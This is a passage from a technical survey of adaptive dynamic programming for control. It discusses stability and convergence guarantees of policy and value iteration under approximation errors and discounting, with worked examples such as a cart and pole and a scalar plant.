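which is stable exactly when $6f>8$ and $f^2 > 6f-8$. The stabilising gains are those between $4/3$ and 2 and those above 4. Gains from 2 to 4 do not stabilise the plant. If pushing has a cost and the starting states cover every direction, the average cost grows without limit towards both ends of each range, so each range contains a minimum of its own. Gradient descent from $f=1.5$ with small steps settles in the lower range even if the best gain lies above 4. At that point the gradient is zero and the policy is not optimal, which gradient domination would have ruled out.

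Krauth and colleagues named partial observation as an open question for model-free methods. In a noise-free observable system, the controller can reconstruct the state from a long enough record of past outputs and inputs. Using that record as the state gives an LQR-type problem again, but with more weights to identify and a need for more excitation to identify them. With sensor noise, the reconstruction is only an estimate, and its errors affect every later evaluation.

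## What is proved for nonlinear systems when approximation errors are small

In LQR, a small set of parameters describes each value function exactly, but few nonlinear systems allow this. Proofs for nonlinear systems must also account for the region of states where a value function is valid and for the error in approximating it.

### Policy iteration in continuous time

Most of the continuous-time theory concerns systems that are affine in the control, which means that the push enters the equations linearly even if the rest of the motion is nonlinear:

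$$\dot x = a(x) + b(x)u, \qquad g(x,u) = q(x) + u^\top R u.$$

The cart and pole belongs to this class. Here $a$ is the motion without a push, $b$ is the effect of the push, and $q$ is a cost that is zero only at the target. As the time step shrinks to zero, the Bellman equation becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation:

$$\min_u \big[\nabla V^*(x)^\top (a(x)+b(x)u) + q(x) + u^\top R u\big] = 0, \qquad V^*(0)=0.$$

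The bracket is quadratic in $u$, so there is a formula for the best action, and substituting it removes the minimum:

$$u^*(x) = -\tfrac12 R^{-1} b(x)^\top \nabla V^*(x), \qquad \nabla V^{*\top} a - \tfrac14 \nabla V^{*\top} b R^{-1} b^\top \nabla V^* + q = 0.$$

The unknown gradient appears squared, which makes the equation hard to solve. For a fixed policy $\pi$ the square disappears. Policy evaluation solves the resulting linear equation, the generalised HJB equation, and policy improvement reuses the formula for the best action:

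$$\nabla V^{\pi}(x)^\top (a(x)+b(x)\pi(x)) + q(x) + \pi(x)^\top R\,\pi(x) = 0, \qquad \pi'(x) = -\tfrac12 R^{-1} b(x)^\top \nabla V^{\pi}(x).$$

For a linear system with quadratic cost, this is Kleinman's method. The stability argument also carries over, because completing the square gives the rate of change of the old value function under the new policy:

$$\frac{d}{dt}V^\pi = -q - \pi'^\top R\,\pi' - (\pi'-\pi)^\top R\,(\pi'-\pi).$$

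The right side is negative everywhere except at the target, so the old value function is again a Lyapunov function for the next policy.

For the scalar system $\dot x = x^3 + u$ with cost $x^2+u^2$, the initial policy $u=-2x$ moves the state towards zero only if $|x|<\sqrt2$, because beyond that point the cubic term is larger than the control. The policy's value function is $2.5\ln\frac{2}{2-x^2}$, which grows without limit as $|x|$ approaches $\sqrt2$, so no quadratic or other polynomial can approximate it closely all the way to that boundary. The next policy is $u=-2.5x/(2-x^2)$, which applies much stronger control near the boundary. At $x=1$, the magnitude of the control goes from 2 to 2.5 and then to 2.417 over two iterations, and the optimal magnitude is 2.414. Policy iteration is still a Newton-type method in this example, and it still converges quickly.

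### Two gaps in the usual theorem

ADP papers usually cite the convergence theorem for nonlinear systems in the following form. The designer picks a bounded region $\Omega$ and a starting policy that is admissible on it, meaning that the policy is continuous, brings every state in $\Omega$ to the target and has finite cost. If this form were right, every later policy would also be admissible, and therefore stable, on $\Omega$. The value would never rise at any state, and the largest gap between the value and the optimum over $\Omega$ would tend to zero.

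Ehring, Azmi and Haasdonk (2025), in *On the Convergence of the Policy Iteration for Infinite-Horizon Nonlinear Optimal Control*, found that the original proofs do not support this version. In the first rigorous continuous-time analyses (1979 and 1984), George Saridis and co-workers assumed that the value function is differentiable at every iteration. Three works from 1995 to 1998 cited the result as if admissibility guaranteed differentiability, and at least five later papers repeated the mistake.

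The assumption matters because the policy update uses the whole gradient. If a policy is merely continuous and admissible, its value function has a derivative along each trajectory, since cost accrues smoothly along it. But cost may change abruptly between neighbouring trajectories, and then the gradient does not exist. A value function is also generally about as smooth as its policy, and the next policy depends on that function's gradient, so each round may lose one derivative until none are left.

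Another gap is that an improved policy may steer the state out of $\Omega$, where nobody has computed a value. The old value function decreases along the new trajectory, but the state can still leave because the edge of $\Omega$ need not follow a level curve of that function. Suppose $\Omega$ includes only cart positions within one metre of the middle of the track. An improved policy might run the cart out to 1.1 metres to catch the pole, and the controller has no valid gradient there.

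Ehring and colleagues solve the smoothness problem by assuming that the dynamics, the cost and the starting policy are infinitely differentiable, and that the starting policy drives nearby states to the target exponentially fast. Every later value function and policy is then infinitely differentiable. They also replace $\Omega$ with a set $\{x : V^\pi(x)<c\}$ that lies well inside it. $V^\pi$ decreases along trajectories under the new policy, so the state cannot leave this set. However, $V^\pi$ may no longer be a Lyapunov function for the policy after next. Each round therefore needs a new set, built from the new value function inside the previous set, so the region shrinks.

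With this repair, every policy is stabilising on its own region, and the value never rises at any state that remains in the region. Convergence to the optimum also requires a region that remains after all the shrinking and that the state never leaves under the optimal policy. On each closed, bounded subset of that region, the first and second derivatives of all the value functions must stay within common bounds. These conditions concern the whole infinite sequence, so a designer cannot check them in advance. The theorem also gives no convergence rate.

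The regions may shrink to the target point alone, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Ehring and colleagues have no condition that rules this out, although the regions soon settled to an oval in their simulated oscillator. Engineers who keep $\Omega$ fixed often have no trouble, and Ehring and colleagues suggest this is because the value functions in many textbook problems seem to be analytic. An analytic function that is correct near the target is correct throughout the region on which it is analytic.

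If $\Omega$ is the whole state space, it does not need to shrink. The starting policy must then stabilise the plant from every state, and the optimal cost must grow without limit as the state moves away from the target. LQR meets these conditions, and its decreasing cost matrices provide the bounds on the derivatives. Ehring and colleagues consider it unrealistic, for nonlinear systems in general, to start with a policy that stabilises the plant from every state.

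### Value iteration with a bounded error

So far each policy evaluation has been exact. No formula for the cart and pole's value function is available, so the designer fits a critic to approximate it and accepts some error. The most explicit limits on this error are for value iteration in discrete time, with dynamics $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$ and running cost $g$.

In 2008, Al-Tamimi, Lewis and Abu-Khalaf proved that value iteration from $V_0=0$ converges to the optimum for nonlinear systems if the critic reproduces every update exactly, according to Heydari's *Stabilizing Value Iteration with and without Approximation Errors* (2014). Their result does not guarantee that every policy along the way is stable, as the one-number pole example showed. Exactness is also a strong assumption. Each update builds on the previous critic, so errors propagate, and Heydari compares their possible build-up to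 resonance.

Heydari instead starts from the value function of an admissible policy and includes the error $\epsilon_i$ of each fit:

$$V_{i+1}(x) = \min_u\big[g(x,u)+V_i(f(x,u))\big] + \epsilon_i(x).$$

Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that attains the minimum. Rearranging gives the change in $V_i$ over one step under that policy:

$$V_i\big(f(x,\pi_i(x))\big) - V_i(x) = -g(x,\pi_i(x)) - \epsilon_i(x) + \big[V_{i+1}(x)-V_i(x)\big].$$

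If the right side is negative away from the target, $V_i$ is a Lyapunov function and $\pi_i$ is stabilising. This requires the running cost to exceed the fitting error plus any rise in the estimate between iterations. For the one-number pole, with the estimate initialised at zero, the estimate rises from $x^2$ to $3x^2$. This rise of $2x^2$ cancels the running cost, so the policy $u=-x$ only holds the tilt constant.

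Heydari proves that if value iteration has an admissible start and no fitting error, its estimates never rise, so every policy it produces is stabilising. The estimates also converge to the optimum and remain continuous, even where the best action jumps. Under these conditions, value iteration has the same three guarantees as policy iteration but loses its usual advantage of not needing a stabilising start.

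For the case with errors, Heydari assumes that at every iteration and every state in the region

$$|\epsilon_i(x)| \le c\,g(x,0), \qquad 0\le c<1,$$

where $g(x,0)$ is the running cost of not pushing. The estimates then stay between those of two exact value iterations, one with $c\,g(x,0)$ subtracted from the running cost and one with it added. Convergence weakens to staying in a band around the optimum that narrows as $c$ falls. The estimates may now rise from one iteration to the next, so improvement at every step is lost, but the proof limits how far they can rise. If the cost of the starting policy is at most $\kappa\,g(x,0)$ for some number $\kappa$, every policy is stabilising as long as

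$$c < 1+2\kappa-\sqrt{4\kappa^2+4\kappa}.$$

For large $\kappa$ the limit is about $1/(4\kappa)$. A starting policy that brings the state back slowly has a high total cost, so it allows only small errors. For the one-number pole with starting gain 1.5, $\kappa$ is 4.33 and the limit is 0.052, so each fit must be accurate to about 1.2% of the starting value function. The limit is conservative, since every policy on this pole remains stabilising even at $c=0.5$ if the errors are multiples of $x^2$.

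### Regions of attraction and changing policies

A policy's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the plant returns to the target. Heydari estimates this region as the largest set of the form $\{x : V_i(x)\le r\}$ that fits inside the region where the critic was trained. The value falls at each step, so a trajectory that starts in this set never leaves it, and the critic stays valid throughout. Trajectories that start outside the set may also return to the target, but the proof does not cover them.

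During online learning, the policy changes while the plant runs. Stability of each policy on its own is then not enough, since switching between two stabilising controllers can drive a plant away from the target if each lets the state swing outwards before bringing it in. Heydari (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Optimal Adaptive Control using Value Iteration with Approximation Errors*, lets each policy run for any number of steps before the next one takes over. The state still converges to the target if it stays in the training region and

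$$c < 1+4\kappa-\sqrt{16\kappa^2+8\kappa},$$

which is about half the limit for a single fixed policy. This result also comes with an estimated region of attraction, though the estimate depends on the optimal value function, which the designer does not know exactly.

Heydari checked the fixed-policy condition on a simulated Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables. The starting policy had $\kappa\approx24$, so $c$ had to be below 0.010. The largest value of $c$ on a test grid was 0.0021, which would also satisfy the limit of about 0.005 for changing policies. These proofs assume that the controller computes the minimising action directly from the critic, and a trained actor would add another error.

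In 2013 Derong Liu and Qinglai Wei instead measured errors as a multiple of the exact value function. Heydari objects that their limit on this multiple is hard to verify because it depends on the optimal value function. In 2014 Wei and Liu proposed a method that starts from a scaled control Lyapunov function, a function whose value some action can always reduce. This removes the need for an admissible starting policy and keeps the later policies stabilising. But finding such a function is similarly difficult, because a designer can derive a stabilising policy from it.

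### Errors at the target and early stopping

The running cost is zero at the target, so Heydari's condition requires the fitting error to be zero there too. A typical neural network has some error everywhere. For the pole whose only state is its tilt $x$, a constant error of 0.001 exceeds the condition's limit of $0.052x^2$ at every tilt below about 0.14.

*Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration* (Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues, 2019) drops the requirement that errors vanish at the target. It proves practical stability, meaning that the state settles in a neighbourhood of the target, which the designer can shrink by reducing the errors. The analysis also covers an inexact actor and a discounted cost. It assumes that the state stays in a compact region, that a state far from the target can be detected from the running cost (detectability),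 and that the approximate value is small near the target. The guarantee applies only to policies from a sufficiently late iteration onwards.

Value iteration is usually stopped once two successive estimates differ by less than a fixed tolerance everywhere in the region. In *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026) point out that this may never happen, because in general the estimates converge only at each state separately. They prove that it does happen under stabilisability and detectability conditions that a designer can test beforehand. They also show how to choose the tolerance so that the final policy is stabilising and its estimate is within a known distance of the optimum.

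Suppose there is no fitting error and the algorithm stops when successive estimates differ by at most half of $g(x,0)$. Then, by the earlier equation for the change in $V_i$, the value falls by at least half the running cost at every step, so the policy is stabilising. On the one-number pole started from zero, the algorithm stops when the estimate moves from $4x^2$ to $4.2x^2$, and the corresponding gain is 1.6. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, the value is sure to fall only where the running cost exceeds 0.01, so in general this gives practical stability. Granzotto and colleagues need no stabilising start, but they guarantee stability only for the final policy, and their proofs assume that every iteration is exact.

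### Learning while the plant runs

In 2010 Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Frank Lewis published an online actor-critic algorithm in which both networks adapt continuously while the controller runs the plant. The critic adjusts its weights to reduce the error in the HJB equation. The actor's update follows the critic and includes extra terms that keep the system stable. The algorithm never fully evaluates a policy, so there are no separate rounds over which to prove that the policy improves.

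The guarantee proved for nonlinear systems with small approximation errors is uniform ultimate boundedness. A signal is uniformly ultimately bounded if, from every starting point in a stated region, it enters a ball after some time and stays there. The ball's radius must be the same for all starting points, though the time to enter it may vary. In Vamvoudakis and Lewis's theorem, the signal contains the plant state and the weight errors of both networks, so bounded weights during learning are an explicit conclusion. This guarantee is weaker than stability and convergence to the optimum, because it only ensures that the signal ends up near the desired point.

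Proofs of this kind usually find a positive function $L$ of the combined error $z$ that satisfies an inequality such as

$$\dot L \le -\alpha\|z\|^2 + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ comes from the part of the value function that the critic cannot represent. $L$ falls whenever $\|z\|$ is greater than $\sqrt{\eta/\alpha}$, so $z$ ends up in a level set of $L$ that contains the ball of this radius. Inside that set, the error may wander without ever converging. A large set can make the guarantee worthless, since a bound of 40 degrees on the angle of the pole is still a bound.

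The theorem assumes a compact region, enough hidden units and persistence of excitation. These assumptions can conflict, because the excitation may drive the state out of the region where the approximation is good.

Jiang and Jiang (2013), in *Robust Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Optimal Nonlinear Control Design*, keep the separate rounds of policy iteration and extend the data-based method for linear systems. For a plant with one input and control penalty $r$, let $v_i$ be the difference between the input that the plant receives and the policy $\pi_i$. Then over any time interval

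$$V_i(x(t+T)) - V_i(x(t)) = -\int_t^{t+T}\big[q(x)+r\,\pi_i(x)^2+2r\,\pi_{i+1}(x)\,v_i\big]\,d\tau.$$

As in the linear case, the unknown dynamics do not appear. Jiang and Jiang write $V_i$ and $\pi_{i+1}$ as weighted sums of basis functions and find all the weights together by least squares. They prove that in each round the results approach those of exact policy iteration as the number of basis functions grows. For any tolerance, a finite number of rounds and basis functions brings both the value function and the policy within that tolerance of the optimum. This is a weaker form of convergence, with no formula for how many rounds or basis functions are needed.

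The proof assumes persistence of excitation and a state that stays in the region during learning. The second assumption holds if the region is invariant, a property that Ehring and colleagues found missing from the usual theorem. Jiang and Jiang also rely on the exact theorem for the whole state space, so their proof requires differentiable value functions too.

Jiang and Jiang's robust redesign handles unmodelled parts of the plant. Suppose the cart carries a tank of water and no sensor measures the sloshing. The cart and the water disturb each other. Jiang and Jiang assume that the unmodelled part is input-to-state stable, so the sloshing stays small if the cart moves little. They then multiply the learned policy by a factor greater than 1, which makes the cart and pole less sensitive to the water. If a disturbance always shrinks as it passes from the cart to the water and back, the whole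 system is stable, and the proof gives an estimated region of attraction. The redesign tolerates a specific class of modelling errors but sacrifices some optimality. The error in the learned policy must still be small relative to the distance from the target.

In *Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees*, Meng, Wang and Zhao (2025) try to remove the need for a stabilising initial policy. Their algorithm fits a local linear model to recent changes in the state and input, updates the fit at every time step, and runs policy iteration on the model. A small enough discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the initial value finite even if the first policy is unstable. After enough iterations, the policy achieves practical stability, meaning that the state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target.

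Improvement at every step does hold for their estimated values, but largely because they assume it. One condition of the theorem is that the next policy, followed by the current estimate of future cost, costs no more than the current estimate. For the optimum, they bound the difference between the model's value and the true value by

$$\frac{\gamma L\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest model error and $L$ measures how quickly the running cost changes with the state. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma=0.99$. The derivation also charges the same error $\varepsilon$ at every time step. If a model predicts many steps ahead on an unstable plant, its errors can compound, and the bound does not account for this.

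### What universal approximation leaves open

All the error-tolerant proofs need a critic that is accurate enough. Authors often justify this assumption with the universal approximation theorem, which states that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some network with enough units stays within that tolerance everywhere on the region. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't give the size of the network or show that training will find the weights.

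Size can be a problem even for simple critics. A polynomial of degree four with no constant term has 14 coefficients for a system with two states, 69 for the cart and pole, and 10,625 for a robot with 20 states. The theorem does not show whether degree four is enough.

With fixed features, least squares finds the weights that best fit the samples. In a deep network, the features change during training and the fitting problem is not convex, so the optimiser may stop at a poor fit. Postoyan and colleagues distinguish errors due to the limited power of the approximator from errors due to limited samples, and their stability theorem assumes that tuning can make the total error as small as desired. Adding neurons to a network trained by gradient descent reduces the smallest error that some choice of weights could achieve, but the error that training reaches may stay the same or grow.

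An accurate value estimate also does not guarantee a good policy. In continuous time the policy depends on the critic's gradient, which can be wrong even when the critic's values are accurate. Adding a ripple of $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to the critic changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. In the system $\dot x=x^3+u$, this shifts the control input by up to 0.5. At $x=0.1$ the optimal input has a magnitude of only about 0.1, so the ripple can give the input the wrong sign.

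The accuracy condition must also hold at every iteration. The critic fits a new function each time, and that function depends on the previous critic, so a good fit at one iteration does not guarantee a good fit at the next. A designer can measure the error after each iteration, as Heydari did with 1,681 grid points for two state variables. The same spacing takes about 2.8 million points for the four state variables of the cart and pole, and more than $10^{16}$ for ten. These measurements cover only the grid points. To extend them to the states in between, the designer needs a bound on how quickly the error can change with the state.

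## How errors and discounting weaken policy iteration

Most stability proofs in ADP assume that future costs count as much as present ones. Deep reinforcement learning almost always discounts future costs, which can make the optimal policy unstable even when the model and values are exact. When the values contain errors, policy iteration can also produce a policy worse than the previous one, and the policies may never converge.

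### A discounted optimum can be unstable

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, show how to absorb the discount factor of an LQR problem into the plant. Define $\hat x_k = \gamma^{k/2}x_k$ and $\hat u_k = \gamma^{k/2}u_k$. Then

$$\hat x_{k+1} = \sqrt\gamma A\,\hat x_k + \sqrt\gamma B\,\hat u_k, \qquad \sum_k \gamma^k\big(x_k^\top S x_k + u_k^\top R u_k\big) = \sum_k \big(\hat x_k^\top S \hat x_k + \hat u_k^\top R \hat u_k\big).$$

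Discounted LQR is equivalent to undiscounted LQR with both system matrices multiplied by $\sqrt\gamma$. Hewer's theorem still applies, but it guarantees stability only for this scaled system. The optimal gain drives the scaled state $\hat x_k = \gamma^{k/2} x_k$ to zero, but the real state $x_k$ may still grow.

Discounting can make the optimal policy unstable, as it does for the one-state plant $x_{k+1}=1.2x_k+u_k$ with running cost $0.01x^2+u^2$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The Riccati equation for the scaled plant gives $P=0.0342$ and an optimal gain of 0.020, so the state grows by a factor of 1.18 per step. Doing nothing costs $0.0357x^2$, only 4% more than the optimum, because the discount halves the weight of each successive step while the squared state grows by a factor of 1.44. Without discounting, the optimal gain is 0.384 and the state shrinks by a factor of 0.816 per step.

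With a discounted cost, policy iteration can lose stability even when it starts from a stabilising policy. The gain 0.5 multiplies the state by 0.7 at each step. One exact round of policy iteration changes the gain to 0.176, which multiplies the state by 1.024, while the discounted cost falls from $0.344x^2$ to $0.086x^2$. The discounted cost still improves in every round and converges at the fast rate, but not every policy is stabilising.

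The Bellman equation shows where the stability proof breaks down. With discounting, the value changes over one step by

$$V^\pi(x_{k+1}) - V^\pi(x_k) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big[(1-\gamma)V^\pi(x_k) - g(x_k,\pi(x_k))\Big].$$

The value falls only where the running cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)V^\pi$. For continuous time, *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that when costs are discounted with time constant $\tau$, each eigenvalue of the actual controlled plant lies $1/(2\tau)$ to the right of its counterpart in the scaled plant. A short time constant can therefore move an eigenvalue into the unstable half of the complex plane.

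### When discounted policies stabilise

Gaitsgory and colleagues turn the equation for the change in value into a test. If the optimal value function satisfies

$$V^*(x) \le C\min_u g(x,u) \quad\text{for all } x, \qquad C < \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

then it is a Lyapunov function and the optimal policy is stabilising. If the condition holds without discounting for some $C$, it also holds for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1. An engineer can check it with any upper bound on $V^*$, such as the cost of a known policy.

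The test can be far too strict. On the plant with $a=1.2$, it requires $\gamma$ above 0.978, although the optimal policy is stabilising whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8. Gaitsgory and colleagues report a similar gap for a two-state plant, where the test requires $\gamma$ above about 0.846 but the optimal policy remains stabilising down to about 0.311. Replacing $\min_u g(x,u)$ with the cost of the optimal action lowers the test's limit to 0.334. Between 0.311 and 0.334, the optimal policy is stabilising although its value function is not a Lyapunov function.

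Discounting also reduces the tolerance for errors. Gaitsgory and colleagues prove that an approximate policy stabilises the system if its one-step loss is at most a fraction of $V^*(x)$ and that fraction is below $1/C-(1-\gamma)$. For the same one-state plant, the limit is about 2.1% as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but 1.2% at $\gamma=0.99$.

For nonlinear systems in general, *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves semiglobal practical stability under controllability and detectability assumptions. The designer can choose a set of starting states as large as desired and a neighbourhood of the target as small as desired, and the optimal policy will bring every state in the set into the neighbourhood if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Convergence to the target itself requires stronger assumptions.

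Raising $\gamma$ does not always help stability. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example in which the optimal policy is unstable only for $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12. The plant is stable without control, and the optimal control below 0.02 is too weak to destabilise it. Above 0.02 the control is strong enough to destabilise the plant, and above 0.12 it takes enough of the future into account to stabilise it again. An earlier test based on the value function confirms stability only from 0.97 upwards. A new sufficient condition lowers this threshold to 0.30, and adding a suitable quadratic term to the value function gives an exact test.

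The designer can also change the algorithm. De Brusse and colleagues start from a stabilising gain and move only part of the way towards the gain that policy iteration would use next, choosing the fraction small enough to keep the plant stable. Every gain is then stabilising and the discounted cost never rises. But the method cannot reach the optimal gain if that gain would make the plant unstable. In the two-state example at $\gamma=0.1$, the cost matrix stopped about $10^{-3}$ from the optimal one.

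Discounting can also remove the need for a stabilising initial policy, as in Meng and colleagues' method, because $\sqrt\gamma A$ is stable if $\gamma$ is small enough. *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method* (2025) begins with heavy discounting and reduces it in stages until the gain stabilises the real plant. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) uses the same scaling for controllers with access to only part of the state. The drawback is that intermediate policies are unstable.

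De Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024) prove in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* that exact policy iteration with a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ eventually produces stabilising policies for a nonlinear system. $\gamma$ must be low enough to give the initial policy a finite cost and high enough to make the optimal policy stabilising. In their example with three state variables, the initial policy multiplies one of them by 16/15 at each step. The proof allows $\gamma$ between about 0.77 and 0.88. At 0.86, it guarantees stability only from the twentieth iteration onwards.

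A different running cost can remove this problem. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a control Lyapunov function $W$ that some action can always reduce by a fraction $\lambda$ per step. The running cost is $\beta W$, plus a penalty whenever $W$ falls more slowly than that. A policy that achieves this rate incurs no penalty, so its total cost is at most $\beta W/(1-\gamma+\gamma\lambda)$. The ratio $C$ in Gaitsgory and colleagues' test is then below $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every discount factor. The result is local exponential stability under the optimal policy. As in Wei and Liu's method, the designer must first find a suitable $W$.

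### How errors accumulate from round to round

Approximation errors weaken the other guarantees. The standard result, from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1996 book, concerns approximate policy iteration with bounded costs. Write $T_\pi V$ for the Bellman update of $V$ under the policy $\pi$, and $TV$ for the update that minimises over actions. Let $V_k$ be the critic's estimate of $V^{\pi_k}$, and suppose that in every round

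$$\|V_k - V^{\pi_k}\|_\infty \le \delta, \qquad \|T_{\pi_{k+1}}V_k - TV_k\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value over all states. The evaluation error $\delta$ measures how far the critic is from the true value of the current policy. The improvement error $\varepsilon$ measures how far the new policy's actions are from the best ones under the critic.

The proof first measures the damage from one round. Changing a value function by at most $\delta$ changes its Bellman update by at most $\gamma\delta$. Replacing $V^{\pi_k}$ with the critic and then switching back costs $\gamma\delta$ each time, so

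$$T_{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k} \le TV^{\pi_k} + \varepsilon + 2\gamma\delta \le V^{\pi_k} + \varepsilon + 2\gamma\delta.$$

Following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards therefore costs at most $\varepsilon+2\gamma\delta$ more than following the old policy throughout. The new policy can incur this loss at every later step too, and the discounted sum is

$$V^{\pi_{k+1}} \le V^{\pi_k} + \frac{\varepsilon+2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

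This is what remains of improvement at every step: the cost may rise, but only by a limited amount. An exact Bellman update shrinks the distance to $V^*$ by a factor of $\gamma$. Combining that with the possible loss gives

$$\|V^{\pi_{k+1}}-V^*\|_\infty \le \gamma\|V^{\pi_k}-V^*\|_\infty + \frac{\varepsilon+2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \limsup_{k\to\infty}\|V^{\pi_k}-V^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\varepsilon+2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

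One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from repeating the loss at every time step, and the other from repeating it in every round.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the bound is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy's value lies between 0 and 100, so no policy can be more than 100 below the optimum. The bound is therefore uninformative, even though the critic's error is at most one ten-thousandth of the value range. For the bound to guarantee a final policy within 1 of the optimum, the critic's worst-case error could be at most about 0.00005.

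A smaller $\gamma$ tightens the bound but can make the optimum unstable, as the one-state plant with $a=1.2$ shows. The last column gives the bound's multiplier on $\delta$, which is the same for every problem with that discount factor.

| $\gamma$ | Optimal gain | State multiplied by | $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 1.180 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.299 | 0.901 | 180 |
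| 0.99 | 0.376 | 0.824 | 19,800 |

Bertsekas (2010) notes in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* that the bound is tight in theory, because some problem attains it, but tends to be conservative in practice. If the policies converge to a single policy, a much tighter bound of $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ applies. In the example with $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 1.98 instead of 198.

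### Worst-case and average errors

The bound depends on the largest error over all states, but a critic is usually fitted by minimising the average squared error over sampled states, which does not control the largest error. Suppose the critic is off by 0.01 in almost every state and by 10 in one state out of 10,000. The root-mean-square error is about 0.1, while $\delta$ is 10. Such errors can do more harm than their rarity suggests, because the improvement step selects actions that lead to states with low estimated cost, and this favours states whose cost the critic badly underestimates.

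Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, therefore derived bounds that use weighted quadratic norms. In the simplest version, the critic's error is averaged over a distribution $\nu$ of states, and a concentration coefficient $C(\nu)$ limits how far the dynamics can concentrate the state. No action in any state may make a next state more than $C(\nu)$ times as likely as it is under $\nu$. In the proof above, the evaluation error always enters through a Bellman update, which averages it over the next state. That average is at most $\sqrt{C(\nu)}$ times the root-mean-square error under $\nu$. With exact improvement, this gives

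$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\|V^{\pi_k}-V^*\|_\infty \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{C(\nu)}\;\limsup_{k\to\infty}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\big[(V_k(x)-V^{\pi_k}(x))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

*Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives bounds of this form for a family of methods that includes value iteration and policy iteration. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012) also accounts for errors in the improvement step.

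This coefficient is of little use for ADP's deterministic plants. On a grid of 10,000 cells, a deterministic transition puts all its probability on one cell, while a uniform $\nu$ gives that cell a probability of 1/10,000. So $C(\nu)$ is 10,000 and the error is multiplied by its square root, 100, which is no better than the crudest conversion from an average error to a maximum. In a continuous state space, $C(\nu)$ is infinite whenever $\nu$ has a density.

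Later coefficients are milder. *Policy Search* (2013) describes one that compares the sampling distribution with the discounted average of future states under the worst policy, starting from the states of interest. If those starting states are spread out, this coefficient can be finite even without noise in the plant. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, by Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, uses the average of a squared probability ratio instead of its largest value. But an engineer with an unknown plant generally cannot compute these coefficients, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ typically remains.

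### Error bounds without a discount factor

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the standard bound does not limit the error in undiscounted problems. In *Error bound analysis of policy iteration based approximate dynamic programming*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2015) give what they believe is the first error bound for undiscounted policy iteration on deterministic nonlinear systems. If the approximation error meets a sufficient condition, the value estimates stay in a neighbourhood of the optimum.

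De Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues show that stability can improve a bound. If policy evaluation is exact and the optimal policy is stabilising, the excess cost after $i$ rounds is at most $\gamma^i$ times the initial policy's excess cost at the state the optimal policy reaches after $i$ steps. That state approaches the target, where the excess cost is zero, so the bound need not grow as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

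Recent work applies the Bertsekas–Tsitsiklis bound to reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a controller can avoid failure. The value there is the smallest safety margin along a trajectory, and its sign shows whether the starting state is safe. The undiscounted Bellman update is not a contraction, so it is not guaranteed to bring two different estimates closer together. Adding a discount factor makes it a contraction but changes the value, which may change whether a state is classified as safe.

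Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction from the discretisation instead. They train one neural network for each slice of time, working backwards from the end. Each update combines the value at the next slice, weighted by $1-\beta$, with the value at a nearby state in the current slice, weighted by

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta t_{\text{time}}}{\Delta t_{\text{space}}+\Delta t_{\text{time}}},$$

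where the two step sizes belong to the time and space derivatives. They then apply the bound $(\varepsilon+2\beta\delta)/(1-\beta)^2$, with $\delta$ now the error of a single value update. With equal step sizes, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the bound is only $4\varepsilon+4\delta$. Errors also pass from each slice to the one before it in time, but the weights prevent them from growing on the way, so they add up instead of multiplying.

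This factor is much better than 19,800, though $\delta$ is still a worst-case error over all states. Lee and colleagues test systems with up to 40 state variables, where nobody can check that error directly. They reduce the risk of calling an unsafe state safe by using the lower of two value estimates as the training target.

### Policy oscillation

Even a small evaluation error can prevent the policies from settling. Bertsekas explains this with a greedy partition, which divides the weight space of a linear critic into regions, one for each policy that can be best under the critic. Evaluating a policy gives a weight vector, and the region containing that vector determines the next policy. The process stops only at a policy whose weight vector lies in that policy's own region. Optimal policies meet this condition when the critic has a separate value for each state, but with fewer features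 than states, there may be no such policy. In that case, if the number of policies is finite, the process must end up repeating a cycle.

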